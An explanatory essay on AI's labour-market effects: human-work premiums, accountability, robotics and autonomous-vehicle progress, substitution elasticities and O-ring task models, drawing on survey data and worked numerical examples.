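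The economist Alex Imas extends this to much of the economy in *What will be scarce?* (2026). His "relational sector" covers goods and services whose value depends on a person providing them, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, live performance and craft. He argues that as AI makes everything else cheap, richer customers will spend a growing share of their money on this sector. In US survey data, the richest fifth of households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Rich people may be paying for better food and universities as well as for human attention, so these figures don't measure how much the human element is worth.

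He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats led customers to stay longer, although only the notes need a person.

Part of the argument concerns exclusivity, the pleasure of owning what others cannot have. Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* describes an auction in which 274 people could bid up to $15 for a custom T-shirt. Average bids were highest when the researchers had excluded some people at random. In related experiments, Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that a person would pay more for a good as more people were barred from buying it. Their bidders were anonymous, so they were not simply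 showing off.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI weakens this effect. People bid for physical art prints, and the descriptions varied how much AI was involved and whether the print was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything AI helped to make as reproducible, even when the seller promises there is only one copy.

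The experiment measures the value of scarcity more than the value of human work in general. The two percentages are premiums for uniqueness, so they don't show how much more people would pay for an ordinary human-made print than for an ordinary AI-made one. Imas's account also omits the number of bidders and the margin of error, so it is hard to say how precise the estimated gap is.

### Whether buyers pay more for human work

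In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they were willing to pay more for human-made creative work. Across the 16 experiments covered in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, 27,491 people consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it.

The preference for a human provider gets weaker when people have to give something up for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they were willing to pay as much to finish it and spent as long reading it as those who saw the human label.

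Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested the question in a small market with real payments. In three studies with 1,025 people, participants designed simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent, and others paid to play them. Another AI system designed games without human help, from a single standard prompt and with no chance to test the result. On average, buyers in the first study would pay 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. Professionals from creative industries also lost to the AI, but by a smaller margin. Both amateurs and professionals had expected to win.

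The researchers told only some buyers who had designed each game. The AI's games commanded 6.8 cents more when buyers did not know and 6.0 cents more when they did, and the gap between these two premiums was well within the range of chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human-designed games either.

This is strong evidence against a general habit of paying extra for human work, but it tests only part of Imas's argument. The human designers also worked with an AI, which he argues already spoils a product's exclusivity, and he expects machines to take over commodities like a one-minute game that anyone can copy. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that a relationship between maker and buyer might create a preference for human work that a label cannot. In experiments that Columbia Business School describes, people valued art more for being human-made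 when they had AI art to compare it with, but not when nobody had mentioned AI.

Buyers who prefer human work can also switch to machine-made goods as the price gap grows. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $50 more for a handmade chair than for an identical machine-made one. If the carpenter needs to charge $150 and the machine-made chair costs $120, the buyer chooses the handmade chair. If automation cuts the machine-made price to $20, the gap is $130 and the buyer switches, even though her taste hasn't changed. Imas's argument depends on enough customers spending the money they save on other work that people do in person.

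The economist Philip Trammell doubts that they will. In a comment on Imas's essay, he notes that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet we spend almost nothing on performers, because inventors kept producing new things to buy. AI should speed up such invention. His example leaves out relational jobs such as nursing and teaching, but it shows that what billionaires buy today doesn't reliably predict what everyone will buy once they are rich.

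### When the buyer cannot tell

Buyers can favour human work only if they know which work is human. In 2024 a popular blog asked readers to judge whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60 percent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers in *Beauty Is Human* and found that people were more likely to believe that a person had made a picture if they liked it. Those who had picked a picture as their favourite were 22 percentage points more likely to judge it human-made.

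Among the readers most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made favourite. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, at least a third of readers chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. These readers weren't spending money, and readers of one blog are not typical buyers. But if the same thing happens in shops, customers who want human work will often buy AI work without knowing it.

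A lasting premium for such work would therefore need a way to prove who made it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for building one, but acknowledges that nobody has yet documented a durable price premium. It cites Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated work, as an early sign that a separate market may form.

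Proof that the provider is human matters much less for in-person services. A patient can see that the nurse is human, and a customer knows whether a waiter brought the plate. The argument that people prefer human providers is therefore considerably stronger for care, hospitality and live performance than for illustration, copywriting or telephone support, where the provider is out of sight.

### How many jobs the preference covers

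Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in the broad sectors he considers relational. Understanding AI counts 45 million jobs serving patients, students, clients or the public, roughly a quarter of US employment. Neither figure measures how many of these jobs customers would pay to keep human. The largest group that Understanding AI lists is 13.4 million people in sales. It includes people who spend years winning a client's trust, but also supermarket cashiers, and many shoppers already use self-checkout.

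The work of travel agents looked relational, but Silicon Continent reports that their number in the United States has fallen more than 60 percent from its peak around 2000, because most customers had wanted a ticket and were happy to buy it online. The remaining agents sell planning and personal attention to customers who want a human provider, and their relative pay has risen. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies went from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

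### Somebody to hold responsible

Organisations may also keep a person because somebody has to answer for the outcome, regardless of what customers prefer or how good the machine is. Silicon Continent argues that this will protect more jobs than the wish for human-made goods. Firms constantly face situations that no contract covers, such as an electrician and a plumber who need the same wall on the same day. An AI could suggest who should wait, but people more readily accept an unfavourable decision from someone who can lose a job, a reputation or a lawsuit over it. After a failed product launch, for example, the speaker company Sonos dismissed its chief executive and moved on. Company registers, professional licences and courts took centuries to develop, and no equivalents exist for holding an AI to account.

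Accounting gives some support to the idea that legal responsibility protects jobs. Frey and Osborne rated accountants and auditors as 94 percent likely to be automatable, but the US government now counts 1.6 million of them and expects 5 percent more by 2034. It expects the number of bookkeeping and auditing clerks to fall by 6 percent. Accountants sign audits and are legally responsible for them, which clerks usually are not. But accountants also do harder work, so responsibility may explain only part of the difference.

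Accountability does not always require an individual professional. A driver hurt by faulty brakes can sue the carmaker without knowing which engineer approved the design, and a company could accept liability for its AI's advice in the same way. Licensing laws may block that today, but legislators can change them.

If a nursery must have one adult for every few children, it needs the same number of staff even when machines take over much of the other work, whereas a rule that a person must sign the work doesn't set how many people an employer needs.

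## Physical skills: hands, movement and unpredictable places

Nursery staff also dress children, wipe up spills and catch toddlers before they fall. Most adults can do these tasks with little training, but engineers have found them harder to automate than algebra.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

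*CAPEX* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that scored about 98 percent on research-level mathematics, by having it control a robot in a simulated kitchen. The model set a mug under a coffee machine in 3 of 20 attempts, moved an object from the counter to a cabinet in 2, and moved one from a drawer to the counter in none. With a method that adapts the model's reasoning to earlier experience, it succeeded 6, 12 and 13 times on the same three tasks.

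One explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing, balancing and grasping, while people began doing mathematics very recently. People use such old skills unconsciously, so they cannot describe them, and programmers had no rules to copy. This explains the failures of the 1980s well, but it is less convincing now that machine learning can work without explicit rules.

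A shortage of data probably matters more today. Language models learned from an enormous stock of existing text, but there was no comparable record of physical actions, such as how hard to grip a tomato. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric, where too much force distorts the cloth and too little lets it slip. Engineers collect demonstrations from people, which is slow, or let robots practise in simulation. Sexton's *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (2025) describes how training a virtual copy of a robot in simulated physics greatly speeds up learning.

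Mistakes in the physical world also do more harm, because a collision can't be discarded like a bad paragraph. Sexton points out that events too rare to appear in training become near certain over a machine's lifetime. If something strange happens once every million miles, a private driver may never see it. The robotaxi company Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so its cars would meet it about 50 times in three months. Sexton expects mistakes by household robots to do less harm because the robots are light and slow. That is reasonable for a robot that stacks plates, but less so for one that lifts a patient out of bed.

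Finally, a company can copy software almost for free, but it has to build every robot.

### Factories and warehouses

Machines have long done repetitive physical work in places that engineers control. A factory can deliver each windscreen to the same spot at the same angle, so the machine that fits it needs little perception or judgment. Warehouses now use machines in this way too. Amazon had more than 750,000 robots by 2025, many of them flat, wheeled machines that carry shelves. Some firms outside the United States run "dark warehouses", which are designed for machines from the start and operate around the clock with very few people.

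Humanoid robots are meant to automate the remaining work without rebuilding the site. BMW has tried one in South Carolina that moves parts from containers onto trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said such robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

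The chief executive of Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, told the Chinese outlet Chao News in *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) that its humanoid robot can only do simple loading and unloading, at 20 to 30 percent of a person's efficiency. A reporter watched it take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. But a robot needs no sleep. If it ran for 24 hours at that rate, it would do as much as a person does in about five to seven hours, or 60 to 90 percent of an eight-hour shift, though charging and repairs would reduce this. For a task this simple, the robot's price may matter as much as its clumsiness.

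Announced orders are much larger than proven use. Chao News reports that the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has ordered 2,000 humanoids and that the carmaker BYD plans to deploy more than 20,000 of its own in 2026. It also reports that the carmaker Zeekr sent its humanoids back to the laboratory for adjustment after factory training. In the United States, the logistics firm GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

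### Driverless taxis and trucks

Driving is the clearest case of machines taking over varied physical work, even though it takes place on public roads that no company controls. Waymo's driverless taxi service was open to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles (listed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

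Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. It recorded 201 collisions in the third quarter, counting any contact however minor, or 6.0 per million miles. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such figures.

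Waymo's service still needs human work. Remote staff helped the cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. If each case took someone ten minutes, that would fill about 37 eight-hour shifts a day. Human drivers would need about 2,200 shifts a day to provide the same service, roughly 44,000 daily rides, at 20 rides per shift. Waymo also needs cleaners, mechanics and staff who wait for calls, but even several hundred of them would be far fewer than the drivers.

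Cost is a bigger problem. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of Waymo's Californian miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second quarter. The average ride covered 4.25 miles, but the cars drove about 8.2 miles for each one. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or be preparing to serve new areas.

Autonomous trucks are further behind. Motorways are easier than city streets for people, but a loaded truck at high speed takes much longer to stop, so the system has less time to react and a mistake does more damage. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, lists several failures, including the closures of Starsky Robotics and Locomation and the truck projects that Waymo and Uber abandoned. Kodiak retreated from motorways to hauling sand for oil and gas drilling, although its founder now talks of prioritising motorways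 again, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

Aurora Innovation has got furthest with driverless trucks on American highways. By June 2026 its trucks had driven 440,000 miles on ten driverless routes. Aurora (2026) reported no collisions for which its system was to blame, and planned to operate 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. This record is encouraging, but it is too short to show whether the trucks cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because the United States has only slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven.

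Driverless trucking is also unproven as a business. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. From 2027 it wants to move hauliers to a subscription of more than 85 cents a mile, with hauliers buying the trucks. If a driver costs $90,000 a year in pay and benefits and covers 100,000 miles, that is 90 cents a mile, so the subscription would save less than 5 cents a mile. The larger gain would come from running the truck while a human driver would be asleep.

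### Homes, building sites and hospitals

Results are much worse when the objects and the steps keep changing. RoboCasa, a widely used test, puts a simulated robot in simulated kitchens. When its maintainer retested one model on 50 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, it succeeded in 23.6 percent of attempts. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) gives the results for each task.

| Kitchen task | Success rate |
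|---|---|
| Move an object from the sink to the counter | 97% |
| Open a drawer | 73% |
| Turn on the microwave | 40% |
| Set a mug under the coffee machine | 17% |
| Turn off the stove | 13% |
| Deliver a straw (several steps) | 3% |
| Get toasted bread (several steps) | 0% |
| Arrange tea (several steps) | 0% |

Other models do better on simpler tasks. The model in *CAG-WAM* (2026) succeeded 74.2 percent of the time on 24 kitchen tasks built around single skills, such as turning knobs and opening doors, and 99.8 percent of the time on LIBERO, an easier benchmark.

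Longer jobs are harder partly because a robot has to succeed at every stage. *DexArena* (2026) compared six methods of controlling robot hands on 30 separate stages of longer tasks, and average success rates ranged from 28 to 61 percent. At 61 percent per stage, a robot would finish five stages in a row less than 10 percent of the time, if failures were independent and it could not try again. Under the same assumptions, a robot that succeeded 95 percent of the time at each stage would finish ten in a row about 60 percent of the time.

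People fumble too, but they notice and try again. Robots that can do the same improve quickly. In *HarnessPAI* (2026), a wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body picked up a soda can in 72 percent of attempts with its initial program, and in 92 percent after the system adapted the program to correct its errors.

Physical robots have similar trouble. *ω-0* (2026) tested humanoids on 11 household tasks and scored partial progress, because a robot may open an appliance and then fail to place the object or close the door. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) found that performance fell when a robot started from a new position and had to handle unfamiliar objects. In *Foresight* (2026), robot arms succeeded in 8 percent of attempts at a precise Lego task and 48 percent of attempts to pick up three toys. The researchers were testing a way to detect failures, so they did not need the best robots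 available.

Unfamiliar objects may not remain an obstacle for long. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), general AI models controlled simulated robots after seeing a task demonstrated. In eight tasks, every test used objects that were not in the demonstration, and success rates ranged from 75 to 100 percent. But with GPT-6.1-Sol, an attempt took a median of 6.4 minutes, about 80 percent of which was spent waiting for the model to respond.

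Work on people's bodies combines most of these difficulties. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked 12 computer scientists how confident they were that AI and robots could do 13 tasks from occupational exams. The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports an average confidence of 35 percent for a manicure and 19 percent for chemically waving hair, which involves placing rods precisely on a client's head. The experts were also sceptical about the physical side of nursing. ChatGPT came out just after the ratings and soon made the experts' doubts about language look dated, but four years later their doubts about manual tasks look much better justified.

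Building sites also vary. A plumber opening a wall in an old house cannot know in advance what is behind it, and the kitchen tests above are far more predictable.

### Jobs with few tasks

Truck driving scores low on the 2023 exposure measure, which counts only what language models could speed up. Imas and his co-author nevertheless argue that truck drivers and warehouse workers may be in more danger than management consultants. A consultant analyses data, makes slides, talks to clients and coordinates a team, among other tasks. A long-haul driver mostly drives, while other people load the truck and plan the route, so little of the job remains once a machine can drive.

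The number of tasks also affects whether a firm automates. Imas and his co-author suppose that automating one task costs $10 million in software, training and integration. The firm saves the whole wage only if that task is the last one people still do.

Suppose the firm employs 200 people at $75,000 each, a wage bill of $15 million a year. Automating the last task would repay the $10 million in eight months. If the task were instead one of 20 that took equal time, the firm could cut at most a twentieth of its staff, saving $750,000 a year, and would need more than 13 years to recover the $10 million. A commenter on the essay concluded that office workers' jobs may look safe, and even become more valuable, until only one or two tasks are left, and then disappear abruptly.

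The argument is right about incentives, but automation does not cost the same in both jobs. A consulting firm can automate parts of many tasks at once by buying AI subscriptions for its staff, without a $10 million project, while a haulier needs new trucks. But a company like Aurora pays for development once and charges by the mile, so even a small haulier can adopt its system without a large fixed cost beyond the truck. GXO's supplier also plans to provide its robots as a service.

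Truck drivers also do more than drive. US rules require a driver whose truck breaks down to put out warning devices on the road, and Paxton describes this as a major issue for Aurora's rollout because a driverless truck has nobody to do it. Drivers who make local deliveries and unload the goods have more such tasks than long-haul drivers. So Imas's warning applies best to long-haul drivers and to warehouse workers who only pick, pack or move pallets, not to all of the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks.

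### Work machines cannot do and work they do at a higher cost

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a firm with unlimited money could hand the work to machines today. It could for taxi rides in the cities Waymo serves, freight on Aurora's routes, moving pallets in a purpose-built warehouse and, slowly, loading cloth into a sewing machine. People keep these jobs because machines cost more, regulators have not yet allowed them, or firms have not built enough of them.

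No robot available at any price can reliably tidy an unfamiliar house, rewire an old one or wash a frail patient. Even driving a screw can be difficult. Tan Dapeng, an engineering professor at Zhejiang University of Technology, told Chao News that a robot must first align the thread, and that experienced mechanics adjust the angle by hand when a nut is slightly off standard. Manufacturers can avoid this problem on a production line by using identical parts, but repairers have to work with the parts already there.

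Jobs are likely to be less secure if only the cost of automation protects them. Aurora expects its latest hardware to cost half as much as the previous version. In CAPEX, the improved method cut the computing cost of each successful counter-to-cabinet move from $14.57 to $1.43. Skilled repair and hands-on care should stay with people for longer, but robots are getting better at handling unfamiliar objects, so it is risky to predict how long.

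Even where machines are cheaper than workers, building enough of them will take time. Aurora's manufacturing partner expected to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October 2026. If each truck covered 200,000 miles a year, twice as far as the human driver in the earlier example, a year's production would do the work of about 2,000 drivers, less than 0.1 percent of the American total. Replacing half of the country's truck drivers within a decade would take at least 75 times that output. A better AI model, by contrast, can reach every consultant with a subscription on the day it is released.

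## Substitution: what automating part of a job does to the rest

A consultant who gets an AI subscription usually keeps the job, at least at first, and hands some of the work to the AI. The effect on consultants' pay and employment depends partly on how easily the firm can use AI in place of their time, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution (σ). It also depends on what consultants do with the hours they save, which economists describe with models of what happens within a job.

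### The formula behind σ

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, write a factory's output as

Y = [(A × K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (B × L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output, K is the quantity of machines, L is hours of labour, and A and B set how productive each of them is. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, because σ stays the same whatever mix of machines and workers the factory uses. If the factory keeps its costs as low as possible, it will choose

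K/L = (A/B)^(σ−1) × (w/r)^σ

where w is the hourly wage and r is the cost of renting a machine. When machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, w/r rises by 1 percent and the number of machines per worker rises by σ percent. At σ = 0 the proportions never change, as with one driver per excavator. At the other extreme, machines and workers are interchangeable, like the computers and clerks in the 2003 model of routine work.

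Multiplying both sides by r/w gives the factory's spending on machines relative to its spending on workers:

rK/wL = (A/B × w/r)^(σ−1)

Cheaper machines affect this ratio in two opposite ways, because the factory pays less for each machine but uses more of them. The exponent, σ − 1, determines which effect is larger. Better machines have the same effect as cheaper ones, because A and w/r appear together in the formula.

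Suppose workers receive 60 percent of what a firm spends on labour and machines, and machines then halve in price relative to wages.

| σ | Machines per worker | Workers' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 68% |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 60% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 43% |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 27% |

When machines get cheaper and the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 1, the firm buys too few extra machines to offset the lower price, so workers' share of its costs rises. At exactly 1 their share does not change, and above 1 it falls. Across a whole economy, the same arithmetic applies to the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers.

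### Higher wages and a smaller labour share

A worker's hourly pay equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per hour. If the share falls from 60 to 43 percent, pay still rises as long as output per hour grows by more than 40 percent. If output depends only on machines and workers, and firms compete for both, pay measured in the firm's own product never falls, because each worker ends up with more machines.

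Pay can fall once production also needs something that does not grow along with AI. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, separates AI from physical capital, meaning buildings and ordinary equipment:

Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φ × a)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is physical capital, H is hours of work, a is the stock of AI, φ is how productive the AI is, and α is the share of income that goes to physical capital, which Yango sets at 0.33. When the stock of AI grows by 1 percent, the wage changes by (1 − α − ρ) × s percent and the labour share by −ρ × s percent, where s is AI's share of the income that labour and AI earn together (0.206 in Yango's calibration).

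The table applies these formulas to a 10 percent increase in AI. Yango reports the row for σ = 2, and the other rows keep AI's starting share at 0.206.

| σ | Change in wage | Change in labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.4% | +2.1% |
| 1 | +1.4% | 0 |
| 2 | +0.35% | −1.0% |
| 3.03 | 0 | −1.4% |
| 5 | −0.3% | −1.6% |

When the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is between 1 and about 3, workers earn more per hour, but the owners of AI and other capital take a growing share of total income. Above that, adding AI is so much like adding staff without more offices or equipment that each hour of work becomes less valuable.

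The turning point is 1 divided by physical capital's share of income, so it would be 2.5 if that share were 0.4. It also depends on Yango's assumption that physical capital and working hours stay fixed. AI raises the return on buildings and equipment, so over time firms would probably invest in more of both, which would push wages up again. Yango considers a σ above 3 implausible, but there are few direct estimates for AI, and the estimates that support this judgment are mostly for ordinary machines.

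### Estimates for ordinary machines

Measuring σ is hard because prices and technology change together. If wages rise and factories install more machines, the factories may be responding to the wages, or somebody may have invented better machines. In 1978 Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that economists cannot separate the two explanations using only records of output, inputs and pay over time.

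Oberfield and Raval instead compared American factories in places with different wages. High-wage places may also have different technology, so they used wage differences that come from other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. They estimated σ at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a single factory and between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The second range is higher because, when wages rise, factories that use more machines can undercut the others and take some of their sales.

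They combine the two effects as (1 − χ) × σ + χ × ε, where χ measures how much factories differ in their use of machines and ε measures how readily customers switch between factories' products. If σ is 0.4, χ is 0.1 and ε is 2, the result is 0.56, about a third of which comes from customers switching.

Other economists have estimated larger elasticities. Oberfield and Raval cite 1.25, from Karabarbounis and Neiman's comparison of countries, and 1.3 to 1.6, from Thomas Piketty. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which average 0.9. They argue that this average is too high, mainly because researchers are less likely to publish results that look wrong or unimpressive. After correcting for that and for two methodological problems, they arrive at 0.3.

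If σ is well below 1, cheaper machines should have raised the labour share, but in American manufacturing it fell by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. Oberfield and Raval attribute this to changes in technology that reduced the need for workers at any given set of prices, possibly including automation and offshoring. They estimate that these changes cut the labour share by 20 points between 1970 and 2010, and that rising labour costs offset only part of the fall.

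The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how a firm chooses among methods it already has, but AI can give it new ones. If excavators become cheaper, a builder may buy a second one. An excavator that needs no driver is a new method, and an estimate of how builders responded to cheaper excavators cannot predict how they will use it.

### Why AI may have a different σ

In a model by Jones and Tonetti, summarised by Princeton (2026), machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. For example, automating data entry replaces the people who did it, but the firm still needs somebody to speak to clients. An estimate for the whole economy combines substitution within tasks and between them, so it can stay below 1 while machines completely take over one task after another. It may rise once machines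 can do most of the tasks that used to hold output back.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) shows how much the effect of cheaper AI depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. The researchers simulated the same 1 percent fall in the price of imported AI twice, in a model of a Latin American economy where about half of workers have informal jobs, without contracts or social protection. When AI substituted for formal workers, firms' demand for them weakened and people moved into informal work. When AI complemented formal workers, formal employment and wages grew. The simulation doesn't show which case is realistic, because the researchers choose σ themselves.

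The first evidence on what firms do comes from their payments. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, a business-spending company that employs Stevens, to follow thousands of firms from 2021 to 2025. It tracks what they paid to OpenAI, Anthropic and seven online freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr. More than half of the firms that hired through these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there in the same quarter of 2025.

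Stevens then compared firms that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that relied on them little. For every dollar the heaviest users cut from freelance spending, they added about 3 cents of AI spending, while the next-heaviest users added 30 cents. The 3-cent figure is uncertain, because separate estimates in the same study imply about 5 cents (the freelance share of spending fell 15 points and the AI share rose 0.8 points).

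Stevens cannot calculate σ from these amounts, because the records show only what firms spent, not how far the price of AI's work fell relative to a freelancer's. The heaviest users also differed from other firms before ChatGPT appeared, and the figures leave out the cost of any engineers and computing infrastructure that firms paid for to use AI. Still, the direction agrees with other evidence. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports that demand on online labour markets fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for work on AI itself rose.

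Freelance work is probably the easiest kind to replace, because clients have already cut it into self-contained pieces that an outsider can do, and they can stop buying it without dismissing anyone. Employees may lose work in one task without losing their jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that between 2010 and 2023 firms' demand for labour fell in tasks that were more exposed to AI. Its model separates this direct effect from the indirect effects of shifting effort elsewhere, including to an employee's other tasks.

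### Freed time and the O-ring model

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production to jobs. In that theory, one bad step can ruin the whole product. Kremer named it after the faulty rubber seal that led to the destruction of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the paper's model, a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and the firm can rent a machine that does any one of them at a fixed quality, θ.

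Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker has eight hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the four qualities. The worker gives each task two hours, so output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does two of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others, and output becomes 4 × 4 × θ². If θ is 1, the machine is half as good as the worker originally was, but output stays at 16 because the worker does the remaining tasks twice as well. If θ is 2, the machine matches the worker's original quality and output rises to 64.

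| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output | θ needed to keep output at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | – |
| 1 | 2.67 | 19 × θ | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 × θ² | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 × θ³ | 1.26 |
| 4 | – | θ⁴ | 2 |

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none. Suppose θ is 3 and renting the machine costs 50 units of output per task. Automating one task raises output from 16 to about 57, but only 7 remains after the rent, so the firm would refuse. Automating three raises output to 216 and leaves 66 after the rent, a gain that a manager would miss by testing the machine on one task at a time.

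Automating the last task is different, because the worker has no other task on which to spend the freed time and so offset the machine's faults. Once the machine does three tasks, the worker spends all eight hours on the fourth and reaches a quality of 8. Output is 8 × θ³ with the worker and θ⁴ without, so the worker adds θ³ × (8 − θ). That is 48 units when θ is 2, 256 when θ is 4, 432 when θ is 6, 343 when θ is 7 and zero when θ is 8. The firm therefore has reason to pay the worker more as θ rises to 6, but a further improvement of a third, to 8, makes the worker worthless to it. This is why, as warned earlier, office jobs may become more valuable and then disappear abruptly.

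Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks complement each other. Imas and his co-author see the same pattern in radiology, where the US regulator has approved more than 870 AI tools. They think these tools free doctors to concentrate on difficult cases and on patients, but they do not report how radiologists use the time saved.

The result depends on extra time improving the remaining work, but in many jobs extra time stops helping quite soon. If the worker's quality on each task in the four-task job could not exceed 2.5, automating two tasks would give 2.5 × 2.5 × θ², and the machine would need a θ of 1.6, instead of 1, to break even. An employer whose staff had run out of useful things to do would be more likely to cut hours or give each person more cases. Multiplying the qualities also exaggerates how much one weak task matters in ordinary work,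 since clients will usually accept a good report with a dull chart.

### Whether the machine takes the easy or the hard part

The four tasks in the O-ring example are equally difficult, so it does not matter which one is automated. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that it matters a great deal in real occupations. If automation removes the easier tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise. Fewer people qualify, and those who do earn more. If automation removes the harder tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment grows and pay falls.

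About 40 years ago, the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks looked equally routine. Accounting software then took over filing and basic arithmetic but left clerks the difficult problems, such as accounts that would not balance. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent and their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, and left clerks to count and stock goods. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent and their employment grew by 175 percent.

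Autor and Thompson examined 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in each task description was, on the view that people need rarer words to describe expert work. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations), its wages rose by 18 percent and its employment fell. Losing tasks overall separately lowered both pay and employment, as the usual view of automation predicts.

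The same task can count as easy in one job and hard in another. Proofreading is one of the simpler things a professor does, but it is close to the core of an editorial assistant's job. Software that proofreads could therefore raise the professor's value while letting many more people compete to be editorial assistants. Automation's effect on an occupation can also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's early systems took most of the thinking out of warehouse work, and how its current push toward robots may reduce the number of warehouse jobs but make those that remain more technical and better paid.

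The example of the clerks is persuasive, but other causes could explain part of it. Average pay among accounting clerks can rise because the lowest-paid clerks leave, even if nobody who stays gets a raise. Online shopping also greatly increased the need for people to handle stock, so the job becoming easier is unlikely to explain the whole 175 percent increase. The analysis of 303 occupations makes coincidence less likely, although rare vocabulary is an indirect measure of skill.

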